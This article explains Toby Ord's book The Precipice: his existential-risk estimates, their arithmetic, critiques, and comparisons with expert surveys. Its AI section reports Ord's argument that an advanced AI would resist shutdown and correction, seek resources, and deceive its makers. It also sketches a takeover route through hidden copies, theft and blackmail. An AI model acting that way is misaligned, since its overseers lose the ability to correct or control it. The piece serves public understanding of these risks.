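# Toby Ord on Modern Wisdom: The Precipice and the Odds of Existential Catastrophe

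## What is the Modern Wisdom interview, and what is the book about?

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* is a 2020 book by Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. It covers the small set of disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord puts the chance of such a disaster within the next century at about one in six. He considers artificial intelligence (AI) that does not share human values the largest single danger, at about one in ten. Chris Williamson, who hosts the podcast Modern Wisdom, interviewed Ord about the book.

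The interview's number, title, release date, length and order of topics are unconfirmed. What Ord argues in the book is clear, however, and he also explained it at length to other hosts. On his *Media* page, he recommends starting with 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a three-hour conversation from the week of the book's release. He and his hosts discuss the main risks one at a time, then how anyone can learn about events that have never happened, and finally what a great future might look like. That conversation shows how Ord presents the book, but it doesn't establish what he told Williamson.

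### Williamson, his show and his use of the book

Williamson spent his twenties as a club promoter, model and reality TV star, then built one of the biggest podcasts in the UK, according to Eric Jorgenson's *Self-reinvention & building leverage in podcasts with Chris Williamson*. The early episodes focused on fitness. In July 2018, for example, three CrossFit coaches talked about mental toughness in sport. The episodes listed in My Podcast Data's *Modern Wisdom* soon become much more varied, with a historian of dictatorship, a boxing promoter, a psychologist who studies psychopaths and a good deal of diet advice. The show had 200,000 YouTube subscribers in June 2021. Podcast Insider's *Modern Wisdom* lists 2.25 million by October 2026, when the show reached episode 1,166.

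Williamson's pitch for *Modern Wisdom* on Apple Podcasts is "Understanding the world is hard. This podcast will help." So the show is for a general audience, and most listeners have probably never read a book of moral philosophy.

Williamson has recommended *The Precipice* to his audience for years. The StoryGraph's *Modern Wisdom Reading List*, a reader's copy of his non-fiction recommendations, ranks it first of 87 books, and the same reader says Williamson considers the first five must-reads. He also included it in an episode on ten books that changed his life. He brings it up with guests who have no connection to Ord. In episode 195, released on 11 July 2020, he told Stefan Molyneux that he had nearly finished it. According to the machine-generated extract in Podcast Mentions' *#195*, he complained that the brightest minds were busy with trivial things while problems on the scale the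 book describes went unsolved. The remark shows when he was reading the book, but not when he interviewed Ord. The book also comes up in his conversations with Eric Weinstein and the journalist Annie Jacobsen, which are listed in Summify's *Toby Ord*, an index of videos that mention Ord.

Ord was born in Melbourne. In 2020 he was a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale questions about the human future and closed in 2024. He had previously worked on global poverty. In 2009 he and fellow philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities. Those pledges come to more than $1.4 billion, according to Edge's *Toby Ord*. He also helped start the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good.

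*The Precipice*, a book about disasters nobody prepares for, reached British shops on 5 March 2020, six days before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. The Guardian promptly printed a long extract from the book's pages on pandemics.

### Power without wisdom

Ord's thesis is that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. In the University of Oxford interview *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he said that people now have "the power to end our story" but lack the wisdom to make sure they don't. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Ord quotes, made the same complaint decades earlier. Ord adds a start date and a name for this period, and a long attempt to measure the danger.

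On 16 July 1945, American scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico. For about 200,000 years before that, only natural events could have wiped out humanity. Ord calls the time since then the Precipice, a period in which humanity can destroy itself and has not yet learned how to avoid doing so. Nuclear weapons are also the turning point in his later interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021).

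Ord chose Trinity because some of the physicists had worried that the heat of the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and burn the whole planet, not because he thinks a handful of bombs could have killed everyone in 1945. Colleagues correctly calculated that this reaction could not happen, and went ahead with the test. But in 1954 American weapons scientists badly miscalculated another thermonuclear reaction, for the Castle Bravo test. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert, but it reacted, and the explosion came to 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. Ord's point is that a few people secretly staked everyone's future on a type of calculation that was not reliable enough for the purpose, though he does not infer from the later error that the atmosphere had an even chance of catching fire in 1945.

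By wisdom, Ord means foresight, patience, and the ability of countries to act together. He argues that these are in short supply, partly by pointing to budgets. When he wrote, the body that looks after the international ban on biological weapons had about $1.4 million a year, less than the turnover of an average McDonald's restaurant. He compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into serious trouble but doesn't think ahead much. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, and if that is scaled to a human life of eighty years, our species is about sixteen.

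The gap also matters because people mostly learn to handle a technology by getting it wrong first. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and the next aircraft is safer. In a conversation published as *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), while he was still writing the book, Ord explained that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because humanity could not recover from the first error. Protections have to be in place before anyone has seen the catastrophe they are meant to prevent, and few institutions work that way.

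Wisdom is hard to measure, and humanity's record since 1945 is not all bad. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and international campaigns eradicated smallpox and began to repair the ozone layer. Ord would not deny this. In the Oxford interview he describes himself as an optimist on balance, and he does not want to halt technology, because humanity without it would eventually succumb to a natural disaster. He claims that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom, which could be true even if wisdom is growing.

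### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of that happening. "Potential" here means the whole range of futures still open to humanity. A catastrophe counts as existential even if it leaves a few poor futures open.

The most obvious existential catastrophe is extinction, for example from an engineered virus that kills everybody. But people could also survive and be unable to rebuild, which Ord calls an unrecoverable collapse. For example, a war or runaway climate change could leave scattered bands of survivors on land too damaged to ever support farming or cities again. Ord also counts a civilization that continues at full strength in a form nobody would want, provided that there is no way out. An example is a world government with surveillance so complete that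 no revolt could ever succeed.

A disaster can kill millions without being an existential catastrophe, because the damage to humanity's potential must be permanent. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe in the fourteenth century, but the population recovered within about two centuries, and anything humanity could have gone on to achieve in 1300 was still possible in 1600. Ord thinks people would probably recover from far heavier losses. Civilization arose independently at least seven times from much less promising beginnings, and survivors of a modern collapse would inherit domesticated crops and animals, as well as already smelted iron in the ruins.

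The definition cuts the other way as well. A permanent tyranny might come to power with few deaths and still be an existential catastrophe.

This makes the concept precise but hard to apply. Survivors of a global collapse could not tell whether it was permanent, because that depends on what happens over thousands of years. A dark age of ten thousand years followed by a full recovery would not count as an existential catastrophe. Readers who expect the book to rank dangers by death toll will find some of its judgements odd, especially those on climate change and nuclear war, because both could do appalling damage without permanently destroying humanity's potential.

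### Why it would matter, and to whom

Ord's case for preventing an existential catastrophe does not depend on a single moral theory. The simplest reason to prevent one is that most kinds would kill the people alive at the time or ruin their lives, which is bad by ordinary moral standards.

Ord argues that the stakes of an existential catastrophe are so large because they include people not yet born. He holds that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to imagine peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second would also prevent every later generation from existing.

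Ord rejects the view that future people's lives matter less merely because they come later. He accepts some of the reasons economists give for discounting future benefits, for instance that an extra pound does less good for someone richer. But suppose that each year of delay makes a life count for 1 per cent less. Over 3,000 years the difference compounds to a factor of 1.01 to the power of 3,000, or about nine trillion. One death 6,000 years from now would then matter more than a billion deaths 9,000 years from now, which very few people would accept.

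Ord also looks backwards. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those still to be born, and Ord takes this up. People alive today owe their medicine, their laws and most of what they know to perhaps a hundred billion predecessors whom they cannot repay. What they can do is pass the inheritance on. To let it end here would break faith with those who built it. (Ord has two more reasons, which he develops less. Recklessness with one's own future is a vice in a civilization much as it is in a person, and if humanity is alone in the universe then its loss would be a loss of cosmic importance.)

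The main objection is that if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so extinction doesn't deprive them of anything. On this view, we have duties to make existing people happy but no duty to create more happy people, because merely possible people have no claim on us.

Ord answers in an appendix on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist. He points out that the view has an implication hardly anyone accepts. If possible people have no claims, their misery is no reason to reject a policy that would fill some later century with people whose lives contained nothing but agony. A defender can revise the view so that future misery counts against an action but future happiness never counts in favour of one. Philosophers have had trouble justifying that asymmetry, but plenty of thoughtful people find it natural, and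 Ord's example doesn't refute it.

His other reply seems stronger. The case for preventing extinction never depended entirely on the unborn, because we also have reasons that concern the living and the dead. And someone unsure about the objection still has reason to be cautious, because extinction is irreversible, whereas a humanity that survives has time to work out what it owes its descendants.

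Still, if the objection succeeds and future people are left out of the calculation, work on existential risk has to be judged like work on malaria or heart disease, by how many living people a given effort would save. It would compare very well if the risk this century were anywhere near one in six, but at one in a million it would not, and the book would lose most of its urgency.

### Safety first, then a long think

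Ord's plan for humanity has three stages. He calls the first existential security, which means bringing existential risk down to a low level and keeping it there. Keeping it low is the hard part, because even small risks add up. If the risk held steady at one in a hundred per century, humanity would have only an even chance of lasting another 6,900 years or so. At one in a thousand, the figure would be about 69,000 years, which is still short for a species that might have hundreds of millions of years left on Earth. So besides getting through the present dangers, humanity needs lasting institutions and habits that keep pushing the risk down.

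Ord calls the next stage the Long Reflection, a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best. They would hold off on irreversible steps, such as remaking human nature, until they understood the choice much better than anyone does now. They could otherwise go on with their lives, and they would not have to agree about everything. Ord sees little reason to hurry, since a few centuries of thought would take up a tiny fraction of the time available.

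This is the weakest part of the plan. Somebody always has a motive to move first, so a delay lasting centuries would need a power strong enough to restrain every group that disagreed. Such a power would be uncomfortably close to the permanent bad order that Ord lists among the catastrophes. He offers the Long Reflection as an aim and mostly doesn't specify how it would work.

The last stage is to achieve humanity's potential. He declines to give a plan for this, since choosing one would be the purpose of the reflection. Instead, he describes how long humanity could last, how far beyond Earth it could spread, and how much better lives could be than the best ones so far. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves...*, his talk for Edge, he says this "wonderful and vast future that's at stake" makes him think harder about present risks. He asks people now alive to take on only the first stage,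 because if they fail, nobody will get to attempt the others.

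## How does Ord reach one in six?

Ord's figure of one in six appears in the last row of a table in *The Precipice*. He discusses the dangers one at a time, then lists his best guess at the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Aird (2020), who built a database of published estimates of existential risk, copied these figures from the book.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
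|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total natural risk | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
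| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Total anthropogenic risk | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

"Other environmental damage" includes the loss of species and shortages of vital resources. "Other anthropogenic risks" include nanotechnology, permanent dystopias and microbes from other planets. The unforeseen risks are those nobody has thought of yet. Ord has since changed his mind about some of the numbers.

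### What the numbers mean

None of these catastrophes has ever happened, so Ord had no cases to count. His figures are credences, or measures of how strongly he believes something will happen. He starts with a first impression of how dangerous each risk looks and adjusts it based on the science. In the 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*), he said he did not expect his few pages on each risk to compel readers to accept his number. He published the numbers anyway because a phrase like "serious risk" could mean one in a million or one in ten, and he thought readers would want to know which he meant.

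Ord warns in the book that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. For engineered pandemics, that gives a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. It is odd to use the same margin for every risk, though. Astronomers have tracked nearly all the large asteroids near Earth and can calculate their paths. Nobody can do anything similar for AI or for risks not yet discovered, so a factor of three looks too narrow for those.

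The estimates also assume that humanity will respond to the dangers. Ord expects near misses and increasingly powerful technology to frighten people into action. If humanity mostly ignores the risks instead, he puts the total at about one in three. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thinks people will probably remove one and could remove both. The one in six figure therefore includes a forecast, for which Ord has no table, that people will roughly halve the danger.

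He dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity can no longer prevent it. If warming passed a point of no return in 2110 and civilization collapsed for good in 2300, the catastrophe would count towards his total for the next hundred years.

### Working the sum

The simplest way to combine the risks is to multiply the chances of surviving each one. Treating them as independent, and leaving out the subtotals, the product is:

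0.999999 × 0.9999 × 0.999999999 × 0.999³ × 0.9999 × 0.9667 × 0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.98 ≈ 0.822

That leaves a 17.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, or about 1 in 5.6. Ord's one in six is 16.7 per cent, which is close enough for such rounded estimates.

The risks are not really independent, since a war between great powers would make several of them worse at once, but this has a limited effect on the total. The total would be 19 per cent, the sum of the individual estimates, if the dangers never overlapped, and 10 per cent, the largest estimate, if they overlapped completely. Anyone who accepts the individual estimates therefore has to accept a total between these figures.

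Removing AI cuts the total from 17.8 per cent to 8.7 per cent, or about 1 in 11.5, so AI accounts for roughly half of it. Removing engineered pandemics as well leaves 5.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and all the natural risks together come to about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 310.

The total is therefore very sensitive to a few estimates that rest mostly on judgement. If the AI estimate alone moves across Ord's own margin, from 3.3 to 30 per cent, the total goes from 12 to 36 per cent. If the asteroid estimate were a hundred times too low, correcting it would barely change the total.

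### What 2,000 centuries of survival can show

The estimate for natural risks has the best evidence behind it. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction is *r* per century, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰. At a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of survival is about one in 540 million, which rules out a natural risk that high. At 1 in 1,000 it is about 13.5 per cent, so survival would have been unlikely but possible. At 1 in 10,000 it is 82 per cent.

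The argument covers every natural danger at once, including undiscovered ones. That is an advantage because scientists only confirmed in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and only proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs. But the argument only sets an upper limit on the risk. Humanity would very probably have survived whether the risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, so its survival does little to show which figure is right.

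In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked this out more formally by calculating how much less likely a 200,000-year record of survival would be under a given extinction rate than under a negligible one. The record is ten times less likely at a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year (about 1 in 870 per century), and a million times less likely at 1 in 14,000 per year (about 1 in 140 per century). Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century is far below both rates. It is closer to the result of another version of the calculation, which starts with the genus *Homo* some two million years ago and gives about 1 in 8,700 per century.

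An obvious objection is that only survivors can look back. If there were thousands of inhabited planets and disasters wiped out the populations of 99 per cent of them, the people on the remaining planets would all have unbroken records of survival, but they would be wrong to feel safe.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that survivors of a very dangerous world should have a short history. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years but takes a million years on average to become able to study its own past. A few species will get there by luck. Because extinction comes so fast, nearly all of them will do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average. Hardly any will have a history as long as humans' 200,000 years. In this simple model, correcting for survivorship loosens the limits by less than a factor of two, however slowly observers tend to arise.

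The reply fails if intelligent observers need a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years. Everyone able to ask the question would then have a long record of survival behind them, whatever the risk. The three researchers find this implausible. Some groups in Africa had art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied a lot. They also checked their limits against the fossil record of other mammals, whose extinction had no bearing on whether anyone would be around to count. The highest of the typical rates they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or about 1 in 5,600 per century for one species. This answers the survivor objection reasonably well and puts Ord's figure in a sensible range.

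The record is much weaker evidence against an unrecoverable collapse. People have farmed for about 100 centuries and lived in cities for about 50. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the same reasoning applied to 50 centuries can only limit the risk to about 2 per cent per century. For industrial civilization, which is about two centuries old, the limit is 50 per cent.

An eruption or impact is also unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe even if it happens. Ord puts the chance of a supervolcanic eruption this century at about 1 in 200, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 1 in 10,000. He is in effect assuming that only 1 in 50 such eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe.

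### Why engineered pandemics rank so high

Humanity has no long record of surviving the dangers it has created. When Ord wrote the book, people had lived with nuclear weapons for 75 years. If the risk had been one in six per century, they would still have had about an 87 per cent chance of getting that far, so their survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high. There is no record at all for AGI or for diseases engineered to kill everyone. The argument that rules out a large natural risk therefore can't rule out a large anthropogenic one, though Ord acknowledges that this doesn't show the anthropogenic risks are high.

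Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, and the risk from engineered ones more than 300 times higher. Humans have survived natural diseases for 2,000 centuries, which suggests the natural risk is low. Air travel weakens that argument because it spreads infections faster, but people now also have antibiotics, quarantine and an understanding of germs. Even the worst pandemics on record left roughly nine-tenths of the world's population alive.

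The gap exists mainly because people can design a weapon to kill, whereas a natural germ evolves to spread and kills its host only as far as that helps it spread or doesn't get in the way. Ord considers three sources of danger: scientists who make a germ more dangerous in order to study it, states that make biological weapons, and small groups that want to kill everyone. He thinks the studied germs contribute little, because even an enhanced one would resemble its wild relatives. He guesses that small groups are a greater danger than states over the whole century. They have far less money and skill, but a technique that only the best scientists in the world can use may be within reach of students a year or so later. If a thousand times as many people can build a weapon, they might include someone with the rare wish to kill everyone.

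This is a good argument that engineered pandemics are more dangerous than natural ones, but it is less clear why the risk should be 1 in 30. James Fodor, whose 2020 critique of the book is among the sources Aird lists, put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 per cent, more than 16,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor added that nobody should take his own figure very seriously, since there is too little information for a sensible estimate. Ord said he had held back "quite a lot" of what he thought about the worst possibilities, to avoid giving anyone ideas. That is responsible, but it means readers cannot check part of his case.

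### Nuclear war and climate change

Ord's low estimates for nuclear war and climate change surprise many people. For nuclear war, he multiplies a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which gives 0.1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. He had expected a higher figure when he began his research. The main threat is nuclear winter, in which soot high in the atmosphere cools the planet and ruins harvests. But the scientists who study it do not claim that it would kill everyone, and Ord finds it hard to see why civilization would collapse in a place like New Zealand.

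Even 2 per cent may be too high. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who models nuclear winter, put the chance of extinction after one very large release of soot at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is at least 200 times lower. But Oman was estimating extinction alone, while Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse and allows for larger arsenals in future. Much of Ord's remaining worry is about effects that nobody has found. Scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first bomb.

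His climate estimate works the same way. Ord hoped to show that climate change could not be an existential risk, but found this harder than he expected. When he wrote, the standard estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and scientists gave only about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lay within that range. With one to two doublings, the warming could be anything from 1.5 to 9°C. But even in the models he looked at with up to 20°C of warming, substantial areas remained habitable. He knows of no plausible way for the heat to wipe out humanity, so his estimate of 1 in 1,000 mainly reflects doubt about whether the models are good enough.

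The table also understates the importance of both dangers, because it counts only the catastrophes they would cause directly. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes other existential risks worse. He guesses that eliminating any chance of a great-power war this century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is far more than the table's figure for nuclear war. His rough guess for climate change is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

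### Are the estimates exaggerated?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in a long series of blog posts that existential risk is substantially lower than Ord and other leading effective altruists believe. He began with Ord's climate estimate, where his case is strong. Ord looked for a way climate change could cause an existential catastrophe and did not find one, but still put the risk at 1 in 1,000. Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that the possibility that scientists missed something is not much evidence.

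However, even if climate change posed no risk at all, the 17.8 per cent total would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To lower it substantially, Thorstad would have to show that Ord's estimates are too high for AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories, which make up about 98 per cent of the sum of the estimates.

He also argues that the largest estimates tend to attach to the dangers that are hardest to examine, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Ord's table fits this pattern. His estimates are 1 in 1,000 or less for asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear winter and the climate, where there is a good deal of science, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 10 for dangers where there is very little.

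Ord could reply that this is to be expected if new technology is the real danger, because the newest things are always the least studied. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was running the first reactor. Both explanations fit the table, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which is right. Still, Thorstad's challenge seems fair for the "unforeseen" line. One in 30 is a high probability for something nobody can describe, and Ord gives readers little to test it with. But replacing it with zero would also be a guess, and probably a worse one.

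### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Another way to test Ord's total is to compare it with other people's estimates. Participants at a 2008 conference run by his own institute gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction by 2100, but they were hardly independent of him. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a more careful exercise, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included 80 experts on the main dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future.

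They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organizers rewarded them both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The medians for extinction by 2100 were far apart, and both were well below Ord's total:

| Source of risk | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by about 2120 |
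|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

These columns do not measure exactly the same thing. Ord looks about twenty years further ahead. More importantly, the tournament's figures cover only extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, while Ord's would also include a world in which billions lived permanently under the control of an AI system. His broader definition could plausibly explain much of the gap between him and the experts. It is a poor explanation of his gap with the superforecasters, because it would require about 94 per cent of his catastrophes to leave survivors.

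Ord's estimate for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' and well below the experts', so he is not more pessimistic about every risk. Like him, both groups rate AI as a greater risk than engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Most of the disagreement is about how large the risks from new technology are. After months of argument, the superforecasters and experts ended the tournament nearly as far apart as they had begun.

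The Forecasting Research Institute has since compared the forecasts with events in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' confidence about AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had been settled. People who had done well on those questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than people who had done badly.

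## Why does Ord give unaligned AI one chance in ten?

About half of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk comes from AI. His argument for this takes up only 13 pages of *The Precipice*. A reader copied out those pages in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, and Nautilus published an abridged version as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020).

Ord begins by noting that humans can choose their species' future, while chimpanzees and blackbirds have no say in theirs. He attributes this to humans' mental abilities, in which he includes communicating, learning and working together across generations. If somebody built a machine with more of these abilities than people have, humanity would lose the advantage that put it in charge. Humanity might stay in charge anyway, but it would need a good plan.

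Researchers have wanted to build such a machine since 1956, when a small group met at Dartmouth College to start the field of AI. By the 1980s many had given up on general intelligence, because computers could do calculus but couldn't recognize a cat. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simulated neurons on data, revived the ambition. Ord was most impressed by how general the new methods were. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero system went from novice to grandmaster at chess in four hours, and the same algorithm passed the best human Go players within eight hours. But games have fixed rules and clear scores, so AlphaZero's results were better evidence that AGI is possible than that it was near.

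### Why a capable system might resist its makers

Ord explains the danger through reinforcement learning, which requires a reward function, a rule that determines which results earn a reward. Designers can write the rule themselves, for instance by rewarding points in an Atari game, or the system can infer it from an expert. A drone might watch a skilled pilot and work out that it should reach its destination without flying too close to obstacles.

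Ord thinks neither method can yet capture human values, because these values are too complex to write down and people's behaviour reveals only part of them. People also disagree with each other and change their minds, and nobody has settled how to combine their views. So any system built soon would get a flawed copy of human values, with important things missing. That assumes its makers are trying to capture them, and some will care more about profits or winning wars.

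A flawed copy may do little harm in a weak system. But Ord argues that a highly intelligent one would have reasons to work against people, whatever its exact goal:

- It would resist shutdown, because it can't earn rewards while it is off. This requires no fear of death.
- It would resist changes to its reward function, because it could predict that they would lead to less of what it currently counts as rewarding.
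- It would seek money, computers and human helpers, which are useful for almost any purpose.
- It would hide all this until people could no longer stop it.

Sceptics reply that a machine clever enough to take over the world would realize that nobody wants it to. Ord agrees, and says that is why it would deceive people. It could know what people want without wanting the same thing. Researchers don't know how to build a system that would notice this difference and correct its own goals instead of working around its makers.

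The argument depends on the system being an agent, meaning something that chooses actions for their consequences. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be much less worried if advanced AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent. But he thinks many of the same problems would remain if the system picked its answers to get the best accuracy ratings, because it would still be choosing actions for their consequences.

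### Taking control without robots

Ord argues that an AI system could seize power without robots. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan did most of their conquering with words, by getting millions of others to fight for them.

He sketches one possible route. The system hides thousands of copies of itself on poorly protected computers around the world, then takes over millions more. It steals money through those machines and recruits people by hiring, blackmailing or persuading them. By then it is as powerful as a large criminal organization and much harder to get rid of. To gain more power, it might improve its own intelligence, invent weapons or manipulate the leaders of major powers.

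Human criminals have already done everything on this list except the last stage, but none of them ended up running the world. So the argument rests mostly on the last stage, which Ord admits is more speculative. As evidence for it, he cites dictators who rose from nothing to control a large share of the world's military power, and humanity's rise from a minor species to the dominant one. These cases show that intelligence can sometimes be turned into enormous power, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

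Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI system might keep humans alive after a takeover, because they might be the most interesting thing it could study. The takeover would still be an existential catastrophe, because people would have permanently lost control of their future. Ord also mentions that people might gradually hand over more and more decisions to AI, or deliberately misuse powerful systems. He finds a takeover the most plausible of the three scenarios, but acknowledges that experts disagree.

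Ord thinks people will build AI despite the danger because estimates of the danger will vary, and those who think it is small will be the ones who go ahead. Others may knowingly accept a 10 per cent risk to everybody because they expect to get most of the benefits. A government could restrain companies within its borders, but rival governments face the same temptation, and checking compliance with a treaty would be even harder than for biological weapons. Ord wants developers to proceed with caution rather than abandon AI, which he thinks could help with the other existential risks.

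### Half of a fifth

None of this produces a number. Ord got his by asking two questions. He puts the chance that someone will create an AI system more intelligent than humanity within a century at about 50 per cent. If that happens, he thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that humanity will come through still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or one in ten

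For the first factor, he relied on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys in which both AI experts and the public answered around 50 per cent. For the second, he relied mainly on the views of people trying to align AI with human values, who found it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who already fear AI are more likely to choose that job.

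### What AI researchers expected

The main survey in the book dates from 2016, when Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21 per cent) replied. On average, the respondents thought there was a 50 per cent chance that by 2061 machines would outdo people at every task and cost less, and a 10 per cent chance that this would happen by 2025.

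Other participants estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their date for a 50 per cent chance was 2136. Ord's century ends in about 2120, so this answer implies a chance of less than half within the century, while the first implies more than half. Ord quotes only the first answer in the book, but his own estimate of 50 per cent is a sensible compromise between the two.

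Half of the researchers also gave at least a 5 per cent chance that the long-run outcome of AGI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Ord found this remarkable and wondered in how many other fields a typical leading researcher would say the same about the field's ultimate goal. About 48 per cent of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 12 per cent wanted a lower one.

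Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a much larger survey from October 2023, with 2,778 participants. Almost all the questions were the same as in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The forecast dates were now earlier, at 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Nobody knows why two such similar questions get answers about 70 years apart. Another change of wording made a large difference. People asked for the year matching a given probability expected machines to manage every task in about 17 years, while people asked for the probability by a given year expected it to take about 34. These dates are therefore a rough guide at best.

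One question in the 2023 survey asked for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, which is close to Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. Ord's one in ten is between the two, although the question had no time limit. He is more worried than the typical AI researcher, but his view isn't unusual. Between 38 and 51 per cent of participants, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

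In a more recent survey, described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People could share that policy view while holding quite different probabilities of catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an expert panel's forecasts relevant to Ord's first factor. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date was 2050. But Ord was asking about something more intelligent than humanity, and the panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet. A system qualifies if it can beat a very good professional at 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks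 in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

### Which assumption matters most

These figures make it possible to change one of Ord's factors at a time and see what happens to his estimate.

| What changes | Chance of AGI | Chance of catastrophe, given AGI | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Ord's values) | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| AGI is half as likely | 25% | 20% | 5% |
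| AGI is as likely as the 2026 panel expected | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| AGI is certain | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe is as likely as the median researcher thought in 2016 | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Catastrophe is very likely | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |

Halving either factor would halve Ord's estimate, but the first has much less room to rise. Even if AGI were certain, the estimate would only double. The second has a much wider plausible range. Ord said that a reasonable chance of humanity no longer calling the shots could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. With the first factor unchanged, that puts the overall risk anywhere from 2.5 to 47.5 per cent.

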